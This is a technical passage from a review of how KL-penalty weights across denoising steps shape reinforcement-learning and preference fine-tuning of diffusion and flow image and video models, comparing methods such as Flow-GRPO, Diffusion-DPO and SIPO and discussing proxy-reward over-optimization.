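In Flow-GRPO, the sampler adds noise of size $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$ over a step of length $\Delta t$. To keep the overall distribution of noisy images correct, it also has to counteract that noise, and it uses the model's velocity prediction to do so. A change in the predicted velocity therefore moves the mean in two ways, for a total of

$$\Delta t\left(1+\frac{\sigma_t^2(1-t)}{2t}\right)(v_\theta-v_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

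Putting this and the variance $\sigma_t^2\Delta t$ into the Gaussian formula gives the per-step divergence that Liu and colleagues use, here slightly rearranged:

$$D_t=\frac{\Delta t}{2\sigma_t^2}\left(1+\frac{\sigma_t^2(1-t)}{2t}\right)^2\|v_\theta-v_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2$$

Their noise schedule is $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, where $a$ sets the overall noise level. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) gives the same schedule. With it, the factor in front of the squared velocity difference simplifies to

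$$\frac{\Delta t}{2}\left(\frac a2+\frac1a\right)^2\frac{1-t}{t}$$

For $a=0.7$, the best setting in Liu and colleagues' noise comparison, this is about $1.58\,\Delta t\,(1-t)/t$. The same change in velocity is penalized 81 times as much at $t=0.1$ as at $t=0.9$. The penalty coefficient $\beta$ is the same at every step, and the unevenness comes entirely from converting a velocity difference into a KL divergence.

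The conversion depends on the sampler. The table gives the factor, divided by $\Delta t$, for Flow-GRPO's schedule and for a sampler with a constant noise level of 0.7. The last column shows $(1-t)/t$, the lowest factor that any noise level can give.

| $t$ | Flow-GRPO noise $\sigma_t$ | Flow-GRPO factor | Factor with constant noise | Lowest possible factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 0.18 | 1.08 | 0.11 |
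| 0.7 | 1.07 | 0.68 | 1.25 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 3.69 | 2.52 | 2.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 14.2 | 10.5 | 9.00 |

With constant noise, the ratio between $t=0.1$ and $t=0.9$ falls from 81 to about 10. Both samplers produce the same distribution of images from the reference model (ignoring errors from finite steps), so a developer could switch between them without noticing that the penalty had shifted between steps.

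The ratio also depends on how one measures a change in the model. Ignoring sign, a velocity change $\delta$ changes the predicted noise by $(1-t)\delta$ and the predicted clean image by $t\delta$. Under Flow-GRPO's schedule, equal changes in the predicted noise receive the same penalty at $t=0.1$ and $t=0.9$. Equal changes in the predicted clean image receive a penalty 6,561 times as large at $t=0.1$ as at $t=0.9$. The ratio of 81 applies to equal velocity changes, so it is the relevant one for comparison with a velocity anchor, which penalizes squared velocity differences directly, often with the same weight at every step.

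Changing $a$ leaves the ratio at 81 but rescales the whole penalty. The penalty for a given velocity change is 32 times as large at $a=0.1$ as at $a=0.7$, so reducing the noise without also reducing $\beta$ makes the penalty much stricter.

As the noise approaches zero, the factor grows roughly as $1/(2\sigma_t^2)$, so the per-step KL becomes infinite for a deterministic sampler. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) ran into this problem with a noise level of 0.001, where dividing by such a small number made terms in the loss explode. A deterministic version of the method worked much better. At that noise level, the factor here would be about 500,000 times $\Delta t$.

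### The penalty in continuous time

As the steps get shorter, the sum of per-step divergences becomes an integral. Suppose fine-tuning adds $\sigma_t u$ to the drift, the sampler's average direction of movement. The vector $u$, called the control, measures this push relative to the sampler's noise. The Gaussian formula gives a divergence of $\tfrac12\|u\|^2$ per unit of time, so

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{path}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^1\tfrac12\|u(x_t,t)\|^2\,dt\right]$$

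Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, use this to treat fine-tuning as a stochastic optimal control problem: steer a noisy system towards a high final reward while paying a running cost for steering. The best control is $u^*=\sigma_t\nabla V_t/\beta$, where $\nabla V_t$ is the direction in which the value function rises fastest. The optimal model therefore diverges at a rate of

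$$\frac{\sigma_t^2\,\|\nabla V_t\|^2}{2\beta^2}$$

This is the continuous form of the earlier rule that the divergence at a step is proportional to the variance of the value there. More noise gives the model a wider choice of next states for the same KL penalty. In Flow-GRPO's schedule, $\sigma_t^2$ is 81 times as large at $t=0.9$ as at $t=0.1$, so if the value were equally sensitive to the noisy image at both times, the optimal model would diverge 81 times as fast at $t=0.9$. In practice the sensitivity differs, partly because later noise overwrites much of an early step's effect. The factors in the table therefore aren't enough to determine how a trained model's divergence is distributed across steps.

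In *Weighted Adjoint Matching*, Beyler and Bach (2026) multiply the running cost by a weight $w(t)$, the continuous-time version of a per-step coefficient $\beta_t$. They prove that this is equivalent to penalizing the path divergence of partial runs as well as complete ones. For example, if the weight is $1+w_0$ up to some point in generation and 1 afterwards, the total penalty is the ordinary path penalty plus $w_0$ times the divergence accumulated up to that point.

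They do this because the tilted distribution can shift the balance between groups of outputs even when a smaller change within each group would raise the reward. For example, suppose points are split equally between two clusters centered at different places on a horizontal axis, with vertical variance 1 in one cluster and 4 in the other. If the reward is minus half the squared height, so that points closer to the axis score higher, then with $\beta=1$ the tilted distribution puts 61% of the points in the tighter cluster, however far apart the clusters are. Similarly, a reward for brighter handwritten digits would produce more eights if eights are brighter on average.

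A high weight early in generation strongly penalizes changes to which cluster or digit the model produces, while a low weight later lets the model adjust height or brightness more freely. On mixtures of Gaussians and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Beyler and Bach found that this schedule gave a better trade-off between reward and the balance among clusters or digits than a constant weight did. That balance can be measured precisely in these small problems but is much harder to measure in a text-to-image model.

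### How the starting noise biases the result

Even with a constant KL coefficient, fine-tuning does not produce the tilted distribution when the distribution of the starting noise is fixed and some starting points lead to higher rewards than others.

In the cats and dogs example, suppose cats have a reward of 1 and dogs 0. With $\beta=0.455$, tilting multiplies the odds of a cat by 9, so the tilted distribution has 90% cats. But under the path penalty, each kind of starting noise has its own optimum. The first kind goes from 90% cats to 99%, and the second from 10% to 50%. Since the two kinds remain equally common, the model draws 74% cats.

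The result depends on how strongly the starting noise determines the animal. If the noise had no influence, the model would draw 90% cats. The model would stay at 50% if the noise determined the animal completely, as under a deterministic sampler, because no change would be possible with a finite penalty. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) makes the same point about flow models, where the bias is largest because the usual sampler makes the image a deterministic function of the noise.

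In general, if $x_1$ is the starting noise and $x_0$ the finished image, the optimum is

$$p^*(x_1,x_0)=p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_1,x_0)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x_0)-V_1(x_1)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $V_1(x_1)$ is the value of that starting noise. Without the $V_1$ term, and with the probabilities rescaled to sum to one, this would give the tilted distribution. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call the distortion the initial value function bias.

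The bias is a special case of an uneven schedule. Drawing the starting noise is the first random choice in generation, and fixing its distribution is like setting an infinite penalty coefficient on that choice. This lowers the reward the model can reach at a given path divergence. In the example, the model's path divergence is 0.29, but its output divergence is only 0.12. If the model could also change how often it draws each kind of noise, it could generate 86% cats with the same path divergence.

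Getting less proxy reward isn't always bad. If the starting noise mostly determines the layout of an image and the proxy is an unreliable measure of layout, the bias could reduce reward hacking. How much it helps depends on the sampler's memory, which developers usually choose for other reasons.

### Learning which noise to start from

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, remove the bias by fine-tuning the distribution of starting noise along with the denoising steps. The penalty then also includes the KL divergence between the new and old noise distributions. The best noise distribution is the original one multiplied by $\exp(V_1/\beta)$ and rescaled. In the example, the model draws the first kind of noise 82% of the time, and exactly 90% of its outputs overall are cats.

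Their algorithm, ELEGANT, first samples from the reference model and trains a network to predict the final reward from the starting noise. It then trains a second random process to produce the better starting noise and fine-tunes the main model from that noise. *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) also optimizes the starting distribution. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that this approach just moves the tilting problem to the noise and requires an extra model.

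Uehara and colleagues tested ELEGANT on eight-letter DNA sequences, for which they knew the true strength of binding to a human protein. The proxy was a network trained on some of that data.

| Method | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| No KL penalty, training only the last fifth of generation | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 0.987 | 0.84 |
| ELEGANT | 0.989 | 0.88 |

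The penalized methods scored about 1% lower on the proxy reward but clearly higher on the true reward. Restricting training to the last fifth of generation without a penalty barely helped, so confining the divergence to late steps wasn't enough to prevent over-optimization in this task. The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of learning the starting noise, because ELEGANT also uses the reward's gradient, while PPO uses only its value.

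### Adding enough noise to forget the start

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues instead keep the starting distribution fixed and choose a sampler whose output doesn't depend on it. For the flow models considered here, the memoryless noise schedule is

$$\sigma_t=\sqrt{\frac{2t}{1-t}}$$

The noise in the memoryless schedule is very large near $t=1$ and falls to zero at $t=0$. The noise added early in generation overwrites the starting noise, so $V_1$ is the same for every start and the bias disappears. In a one-dimensional demonstration, training with the memoryless schedule produced the tilted distribution, while constant noise produced the wrong one.

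Beyler and Bach give an intuitive explanation. Gradually adding noise to a real image until nothing of the image is left makes the final noise independent of the image. The memoryless sampler exactly reverses this process, so its noise and image have the same joint distribution and are also independent. DDPM, the original random sampler for diffusion models, is already memoryless in the limit of many small steps. Fan and colleagues formulated DPOK for DDPM, so the bias should be fairly small there.

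Flow-GRPO's schedule has the same shape, and setting $a=\sqrt2\approx1.41$ would make it identical. This value also gives the lowest possible factor in the earlier table. In continuous time, Flow-GRPO's schedule meets Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' exact condition for a memoryless sampler for any $a$ above zero, but with less noise, the sample's dependence on the initial noise fades more slowly. For one-dimensional standard normal data, the correlation between the noisy state at $t=0.99$ and the final sample is 0.01 with $a=\sqrt2$ and 0.32 with $a=0.7$. At $t=0.9$, the correlations are 0.11 and 0.58. Liu and colleagues train with only ten steps, too few to capture the rapid mixing near $t=1$, so some of the bias probably remains.

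Training with the exact memoryless schedule also lets a developer generate images with any noise level, including none, and still get the tilted distribution. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that no other schedule guarantees this. According to *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, a model trained with a different schedule must also use that schedule to generate images.

The practical loss from switching samplers may be modest. In *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, Sheng, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 at several noise levels and compared noisy with deterministic generation. At 1.2 times the noise of the exact reverse process, training on ImageReward, a learned preference score, raised that score from 0.32 to 1.03 with the noisy sampler and to 0.92 with the deterministic one. Training used no KL penalty, so the result is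 weak evidence about whether either sampler reached a tilted distribution.

### The cost of large early noise

The memoryless schedule requires infinite noise at $t=1$, so any implementation must cap the noise or start sampling at a slightly smaller $t$. Even at $t=0.99$, $\sigma_t$ is about 14, ten times its value at $t=0.5$. *Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems* (2025) scales the schedule down to stabilize training.

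Liu and colleagues found that too little noise slowed learning because the model explored too little. Raising $a$ from 0.1 to 0.7 helped, and raising it further to 1.0 made no difference. Higher values damaged the images so badly that the reward fell to zero and training failed. They don't give the exact threshold for this failure, but the memoryless level of 1.41 is above the range they found to work. The number of steps and the type of model probably matter, since Sheng and colleagues generally got their best results at 1.2 times the exact reverse-process noise, and worse results at 1.5 times.

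*Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching* (Guo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the large early noise by training with a deterministic sampler, which they say converges much faster. They fine-tuned SiT-XL/2, an image model that uses 50 denoising steps, to raise HPSv2, a learned score of human preference. Training on all 50 steps with the random sampler raised the score from 0.183 to 0.279, while the deterministic version reached 0.290. On ImageReward, which they didn't train on, the score rose from −0.66 to −0.08 with the random sampler and to 0.19 with the deterministic one.

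Most of this difference disappeared when training used only the last ten steps. The HPSv2 scores were then 0.319 with the random sampler and 0.316 with the deterministic one, both higher than before. Early noise may therefore explain part of the difference, but it can't be the only problem with training on early steps, because leaving them out also improved the deterministic sampler's score.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the deterministic method no longer targets the tilted distribution. It also can't use the exact KL penalty. In its simplest form, it penalizes the squared change in velocity equally at all the steps it trains on, so the factor of 81 between $t=0.1$ and $t=0.9$ no longer applies.

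## Simplified penalty weights and the schedules used in offline preference training

Many other training methods replace the exact KL penalty with a plain squared difference between the trained model's predictions and the reference model's, which changes how strong the penalty is at each step.

### How the exact weight disappears

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization*, train video models to keep a person's face recognizable as the person moves. A face-recognition network supplies the reward, and the reward's gradient passes through only the last four of eight denoising steps. Their penalty starts from the path divergence and becomes a sum of squared velocity differences over those $K=4$ steps:

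$$\sum_{t=1}^{K}\omega_t\,D_t=\sum_{t=1}^{K}\omega'_t\,\|v_\theta-v_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2$$

By the chain rule, each $\omega_t$ should be 1, and the Gaussian formula would then determine each $\omega'_t$. Shen and colleagues give no values for either set of weights, so how they divide the penalty among the four steps is unclear. The sum also leaves out the first four steps. In their largest model, a separate network handles the high-noise steps, and they freeze it. But in a model with one network for all noise levels, training on the late steps can also change the early ones without any penalty.

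The penalty still reduced reward hacking, which here meant faces that stayed unnaturally rigid. The AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged this problem in 7% of videos from the original model, 58% after training without the penalty, and 10% after training with it. When Shen and colleagues made the penalty ten times weaker relative to the reward, the rate rose to 52%. These comparisons test the size of the penalty but not how it is divided among steps.

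In *Centered Reward Distillation* (CRD), the authors drop the weight explicitly. The method, from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, generates a group of images for each prompt. It then trains the model so that differences in log-probability ratio within the group match differences in reward. Subtracting a group average cancels $\beta\log Z(x)$, as comparing a pair does in DPO. The log-ratio itself is intractable, so Zhu and colleagues add noise to each image and compare how well two models predict the velocity:

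$$\hat R(x_0)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[w(t)\big(\|v_\theta-v\|^2-\|v_{\mathrm{old}}-v\|^2\big)\Big]$$

Here $v$ is the true velocity, and $v_{\mathrm{old}}$ comes from a slowly updated copy of the current model. The paper sets $w(t)$ to 1 "for simplicity".

A separate KL penalty keeps the model close to the original one. When computing it, Zhu and colleagues run the original model with classifier-free guidance, a technique that strengthens the prompt's influence on the image. The model in training doesn't use guidance, so the penalty is already above zero at the start. Without any reward, training on the penalty would make the model imitate guidance. They report less reward hacking, as measured by preference scores not used in training, but this is evidence for the whole method rather than for $w(t)=1$.

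### What a constant weight implies

Suppose a developer adds the same velocity anchor, $c\,\|v_\theta-v_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2$, at every step. To express it as a coefficient times the exact KL divergence, divide $c$ by the exact factor. Under Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, this gives

$$\beta_t=\frac{c}{\frac{\Delta t}{2}\left(\frac a2+\frac1a\right)^2\frac{1-t}{t}}\ \propto\ \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The constant anchor is therefore equivalent to an exact KL penalty whose coefficient is 81 times as high at $t=0.9$ as at $t=0.1$, so it is strictest at high-noise steps and loosest at low-noise steps. This is a calculation and does not show experimentally where models trained this way diverge.

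The same calculation works for a constant penalty on differences in the predicted noise or the predicted clean image. The table gives the implied coefficient relative to its value at $t=0.5$.

| $t$ | Constant weight on velocity | Constant weight on predicted noise | Constant weight on predicted clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.36 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.84 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
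| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.004 |

A "constant" weight can thus mean three very different schedules. For example, it loosens the penalty at both ends of generation when applied to predicted noise, but almost removes the penalty near the end when applied to the predicted clean image.

The effect on the trained model also depends on the reward. Under Flow-GRPO's schedule, a given change in velocity moves the next state equally far at every $t$. If the value function were equally steep at $t=0.9$ and $t=0.1$, the best model under the exact KL would change its velocity 81 times as much at $t=0.9$ as at $t=0.1$, while the best model under the constant anchor would change it equally at both.

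These figures also depend on the sampler. Zhu and colleagues generate their training images with a deterministic sampler, for which no finite KL exists. For their method, the table shows only what $w(t)=1$ would be equivalent to if the model sampled with Flow-GRPO's noise.

### How Diffusion-DPO reduces a trajectory to one step

Offline preference training, such as DPO, doesn't run a sampler. Wallace and colleagues extended DPO to diffusion models in 2023 as Diffusion-DPO. *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) restates the derivation and extends it to flow models.

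Since the log-ratio of a finished image is intractable, Diffusion-DPO uses the log-ratio of the whole denoising trajectory, which is a sum over steps. This would require averaging over all the trajectories the model could have taken to the given image. Wallace and colleagues instead use trajectories from the forward process, which gradually adds noise to the image. The substitution would be exact if the model's denoising perfectly reversed the noising, and it can become less accurate as fine-tuning changes the model.

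The sum over $T$ steps still requires running the network at every step. The sum equals $T$ times the average over steps, and the DPO loss applies $-\log\sigma$ to this scaled average. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that moving the average outside the function gives an upper bound on the loss. Training on this bound requires only one randomly chosen step per example.

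Finally, the Gaussian formula turns the log-ratio at that step into squared errors. Let $e(x_t)=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t)\|^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the noise added to the image. A negative $e$ means that the fine-tuned model predicts the noise better than the reference model does. With $x^c$ for the chosen image and $x^r$ for the rejected one, the loss is

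$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\lambda(t)\big[e(x^c_t)-e(x^r_t)\big]\Big)$$

Applying Jensen's inequality changes which divergence profiles give a low loss. Suppose generation has two steps, and the chosen image's total advantage, $\beta$ times the difference in log-ratios, is 2. Before Jensen's inequality is applied, the loss depends only on that total and is 0.13. Afterwards, it is still 0.13 if each step contributes 1, but 0.36 if one step contributes 2 and the other nothing. The exact optimum concentrates divergence where the value varies most, while this upper bound favors an even spread. CRD has a similar bias because it samples one noise level for each image and squares the mismatch with the reward.

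The derivation also determines $\lambda(t)$. For diffusion models, Li and colleagues obtain $g_t^2/(2\sigma_t^2)$, where $g_t^2$ is the variance of the noise added in one step and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the noise already in the image. The weight is therefore large near the end of generation, when little noise remains. Wallace and colleagues write the weight as a function of the signal-to-noise ratio. For flow models, Li and colleagues get an expression of the same form as Flow-GRPO's exact factor. They say that $\lambda(t)$ is constant in practice.

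A schedule derived from this simplified loss can therefore look more principled than it is. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), some of whose authors later developed Flow-GRPO, starts from the noise-prediction loss with a constant weight. A squared noise error is $(1-t)^2$ times the corresponding squared velocity error, so converting to velocity gives a weight of $\beta(1-t)^2$. The paper calls this a direct derivation, but it relies on the earlier simplification. Relative to the exact KL, the resulting weighting is the predicted-noise schedule in the table.

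In Liu and colleagues' experiments on video models, this schedule led to reward hacking, while a constant weight on velocity errors avoided it. For the same $\beta$, the constant weight is 100 times as large as the schedule's weight at $t=0.9$ but only 1.2 times as large at $t=0.1$, so the two differ mainly at high-noise steps. The constant weight gave better prompt alignment at every $\beta$ they compared, so a stronger overall penalty probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

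### The two roles of the weight

By the telescoping identity, a number that multiplies a step's log-ratio in a DPO loss both scales the implied reward and sets the penalty. In Diffusion-DPO, $\lambda(t)$ multiplies squared errors rather than the log-ratio, so the implied penalty coefficient is $\beta\lambda(t)$ divided by the derived weight. This interpretation is only approximate, because the forward-process approximation and the use of Jensen's inequality both depart from the objective for which the identity holds.

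As with token weights, the two roles can have opposite effects on how far the model moves. Let $b=\beta T\lambda(t)$, and suppose people would prefer the chosen image in 75% of comparisons. The loss for that pair is lowest when $e(x^r_t)-e(x^c_t)=\ln 3/b$. With $b=2500$, a value Li and colleagues give as typical, this difference is 0.00044. Doubling $b$ halves the difference, so the trained model ends up closer to the reference model, but it also doubles the gradient at the start of training.

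Li and colleagues object to this coupling because it makes $b$ hard to tune and forces developers to use tiny learning rates. They remove the outer factor of $b$ from the gradient and replace the sigmoid with a clipped straight line, so $b$ affects how quickly an update shrinks as the pair separates, but not its initial size. On prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human choices between generated images, their method reached 0.2177 on PickScore, a learned preference score, compared with 0.2119 for Diffusion-DPO. The method also updates the reference model during training, and every reported score comes from a learned model, so the result doesn't show whether decoupling $b$'s two roles reduces over-optimization.

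### Raising the weight at high-noise steps

In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) argue that a constant $\lambda(t)$ leaves early denoising steps undertrained. (The paper on discounted rewards is by Kang, Lee and colleagues.) Kang, Lim and colleagues divided the timesteps into ten intervals and measured the average size of the implicit reward, $-e(x_t)$, on 500 image pairs in each. It was smaller at the early, high-noise steps, so the preference signal is weaker there.

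Some of this imbalance may come from the choice of units. In a flow model, the same velocity errors give an $e$ 81 times smaller at $t=0.9$ than at $t=0.1$, because predicting the noise is easier when the image is mostly noise. Kang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, which have a different mixing formula, but noise prediction also gets easier at high noise in those models.

Their first remedy is to sample early steps more often during training, with a probability that falls by a factor of 0.9 from each step to the next. They took this method from *A Dense Reward View on Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion with Preference*. Their second remedy is the schedule

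$$\lambda(t)=1+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{norm}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}(t)}}\right)$$

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, norm rescales the values over time, and $\alpha$, set to 1 or 2, controls how far the weight rises at high noise. For a flow model, $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}}$ is $t/(1-t)$, which has the same shape as the implied coefficient of a constant velocity anchor. Kang and colleagues use this shape because of the observed imbalance, but they don't derive it from the preference objective, and they choose $\alpha$ by hand.

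They warn that $\lambda(t)$ also controls the implicit KL penalty, so a very small weight at late steps can make the model degenerate. The 1 in the formula prevents this. A larger weight at early steps strengthens the learning signal, but by the same reasoning it should also tighten the penalty at the optimum.

Their results suggest that training stops well short of that optimum. The implicit reward was higher for the preferred image in only 48% to 51% of validation pairs with existing methods, about chance, and in 60% with their full method. Reducing $\beta$ from 5,000 to 1,000 in ordinary Diffusion-DPO also barely changed the results. The larger early weights may therefore have mainly made the updates larger, although only a measured divergence profile could confirm this.

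Kang and colleagues combine the schedule with a moving reference model. The current model replaces the reference model every 32, 64 or 128 updates, until the reference model's estimated divergence from the original reaches a threshold. The combined method raised Diffusion-DPO's average win rate against Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 69.4% to 78.8% on Pick-a-Pic prompts and from 64.9% to 78.2% on PartiPrompts. For two other preference methods, Diffusion-KTO and DSPO, the gains on Pick-a-Pic were only 1.1 and 0.6 percentage points. On SDXL, the average win rate was 69.3%, compared with 65.1% for the published Diffusion-DPO model.

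The ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows that most of the gain came from the moving reference model.

| Moving reference model | Early steps sampled more often | Schedule $\lambda(t)$ | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 69.38% |
| No | Yes | No | 67.82% |
| Yes | No | No | 76.84% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 76.95% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 78.83% |

Adding the schedule improved the average by 1.9 points, compared with 7.5 for the moving reference model. Sampling early steps more often reduced the average when used alone and made almost no difference with a moving reference model. Kang and colleagues didn't test $\lambda(t)$ with a fixed reference model, so the schedule's effect in standard Diffusion-DPO remains unknown.

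Each win rate is an average over five learned scorers, so the experiment doesn't measure over-optimization. On prompts from the HPDv2 benchmark, the average rose from 70.5% to 78.1%, but the win rate on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell from 59.5% to 57.8%.

### Clipping low-noise steps

*SIPO* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shifts training towards higher noise, as Kang and colleagues do. Its advice to train less on "early" timesteps appears to do the opposite, but Yang and colleagues number the timesteps from the clean image, so the steps they find unreliable, 0 to 63 out of 1,000, are the last ones in generation. Yang's (2026) slides for the conference talk call these steps "high-noise", but the paper's equations make them low-noise.

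Yang and colleagues identify unreliable denoising steps with an importance weight $w(t)$. The weight is the probability density that the fine-tuned model assigns to a step, divided by the density of the same step under the forward process given the clean image. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the weight fell below 0.9 only in the low-noise range. This is probably because each step's Gaussian is very narrow there, so a small error in its mean greatly reduces the density. The exact KL penalizes velocity changes heavily at low noise for the same reason.

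They propose two ways to use the weight. The simpler one, DPO-C&M, limits $w(t)$ to a range around 1 and multiplies the whole loss at that step by it:

$$\tilde w(t)=\mathrm{clip}\big(w(t),\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon\big)$$

Because this factor is outside the logarithm, it scales the update without changing how large a preference margin the loss favors at that step. The full method, SIPO, instead puts the clipped inverse, $1/w(t)$, inside the logarithm, where it also acts as a penalty coefficient. This inverse is above 1 at the same low-noise steps, so SIPO tightens the implied penalty at the steps that DPO-C&M gives less influence.

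The importance weight comes from a derivation, but Yang and colleagues choose the clipping range. They also tried leaving out timesteps below 60, which widened the gap between the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected images, though both rewards still fell during training.

In the longest video comparison, the video model CogVideoX-2B started with a score of 80.9 on VBench, an automatic benchmark of video quality. Diffusion-DPO raised the score to 81.2 after 500 updates, but it fell to 67.3 after 1,000. At that point, DPO-C&M scored 81.5 and SIPO 81.7. People also ranked videos from the original model and the three fine-tuned versions for 200 prompts, and SIPO came first in 67% of the rankings.

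This is stronger evidence about quality than learned preference scores, but it doesn't establish that clipping prevents reward hacking. Yang and colleagues attribute the late decline partly to reward hacking, but their training curves for Diffusion-DPO show the loss rising late in training. If the model were successfully exploiting its objective, the loss should keep falling, so unstable optimization is at least as plausible an explanation. The two methods also used very different penalty coefficients in the video experiments, with $\beta=2$ for Diffusion-DPO and 0.02 for SIPO, after separate tuning.

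### Emphasizing the middle steps

A third approach puts most of the training signal in the middle of generation. In *Preference Alignment for Diffusion Model via Explicit Denoised Distribution Estimation*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) try to connect each sampled step more directly to the finished image. From the noisy image $x_t$, their method predicts the clean image in one jump and compares the prediction's squared error with the reference model's. For the steps before $x_t$, it uses the forward process plus a correction, which is a sum of running averages.

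At high-noise steps, a clean-image error is much larger than the corresponding noise error, so even a small change in the model can separate a pair enough to make the gradient nearly zero. Here the weight acts as a penalty, which matches the clean-image column of the table.

At low-noise steps, the correction includes almost the whole trajectory and can also make the gradient vanish, but only when it favors the chosen image. A correction in the other direction would keep the gradient large. Together, the two effects leave the middle steps with the most influence. This emphasis follows from the approximations in the loss, but it isn't the exact optimum of the standard objective.

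In a separate test, Shi and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 only on timesteps 200 to 700 out of 1,000. The CLIP score was 0.332, compared with 0.331 for training on all steps and 0.320 for the original model. By this measure, training on half the steps was enough to match training on all of them, but the result is no real evidence that using only the middle steps is better. The full method improved three learned scores by 3% to 7% over the original model. They report no human ratings, so these gains could include over-optimization.

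Their comparison does cast doubt on emphasizing early steps alone. On SDXL, a discounted schedule that favored early steps lowered two of the three scores relative to the original model, while uniform weighting raised all three. This is consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that sampling early steps more often didn't help by itself.

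## How weighting the reward signal by timestep moves the divergence

A developer can also move divergence from one step to another without changing the penalty, by weighting the reward more heavily at some steps than at others. At each step, training moves the model away from the reference model until moving further would increase the penalty more than the weighted reward. Flow-GRPO's loss has a separate reward term and KL term at every denoising step. Multiplying the reward term at step $t$ by a weight $\gamma_t$ therefore leads to the same optimum as changing that step's penalty coefficient from $\beta$ to $\beta/\gamma_t$ instead.

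In the earlier two-token example, the uneven schedule set the KL coefficient to 4 at the first token and 0.25 at the second. Keeping the coefficient at 1 and weighting the reward by 0.25 at the first token and 4 at the second has the same effect.

### Why low-noise steps produce the largest gradients

A random sampler draws the next image as $\mu + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\epsilon$, where $\mu$ is the mean that the model predicts and $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. A policy gradient multiplies the output's advantage $A$ by the gradient of the log-probability of that draw. With respect to the predicted velocity, and ignoring the sign, the result is

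$$A\,w_t\,\epsilon,\qquad w_t=\frac{\sqrt{\Delta t}}{\sigma_t}\left(1+\frac{\sigma_t^2(1-t)}{2t}\right)$$

*TempFlow-GRPO* (He, Fu et al., 2025) shows that under Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, $w_t$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\Delta t\,(1-t)/t}$. With steps of equal length, $w_t$ is nine times as large at $t=0.1$ as at $t=0.9$. When the sampler adds little noise, a small shift in the mean greatly changes the probability of a given sample.

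A large gradient can carry a weak signal. The average of $A\epsilon$ depends on how much the noise at a step affects the reward. If the effect is small and roughly linear, the average is $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\,g_t$, where $g_t$ is the slope of the expected reward with respect to the next image. Multiplying by $w_t$ gives an average gradient of $\Delta t\,(1+a^2/2)\,g_t$ under Flow-GRPO's schedule, which removes the factor of nine. But the random scatter around that average still grows with $w_t$. If the reward is equally sensitive at $t=0.1$ and $t=0.9$, the two steps contribute equal signal, but the low-noise step at $t=0.1$ contributes nine times as much random error.

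He and colleagues reach a different conclusion about the average because they assume that training divides the reward by its standard deviation at each step. This makes the average of $A\epsilon$ equally large at every step, even one that barely affects the reward, so the average gradient also grows with $w_t$.

Under the exact KL penalty, the imbalance doesn't change the optimum. The per-step divergence is $\tfrac12 w_t^2\|v_\theta-v_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2$, so the penalty's gradient contains $w_t^2$. The two gradients balance when

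$$D_t=\frac{\|\mathbb{E}[A\epsilon]\|^2}{2\beta^2}$$

and $w_t$ has canceled. It matters before training reaches that point. Suppose one noisy update moves each predicted velocity in proportion to its gradient. The random part of the movement is nine times as large at $t=0.1$ as at $t=0.9$, and the KL of a given movement is 81 times as large, so the random part adds 6,561 times as much divergence. A real network shares its parameters across noise levels, which blurs this ratio, but plain policy gradients can clearly accumulate divergence at low-noise steps without gaining any reward.

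PPO's clipping limits some of this drift, because low-noise steps reach the clipping threshold first. Clipping also discards much of the useful signal at those steps. GRPO-Guard addresses this by rescaling the probability ratios.

### Weighting by noise or by step length

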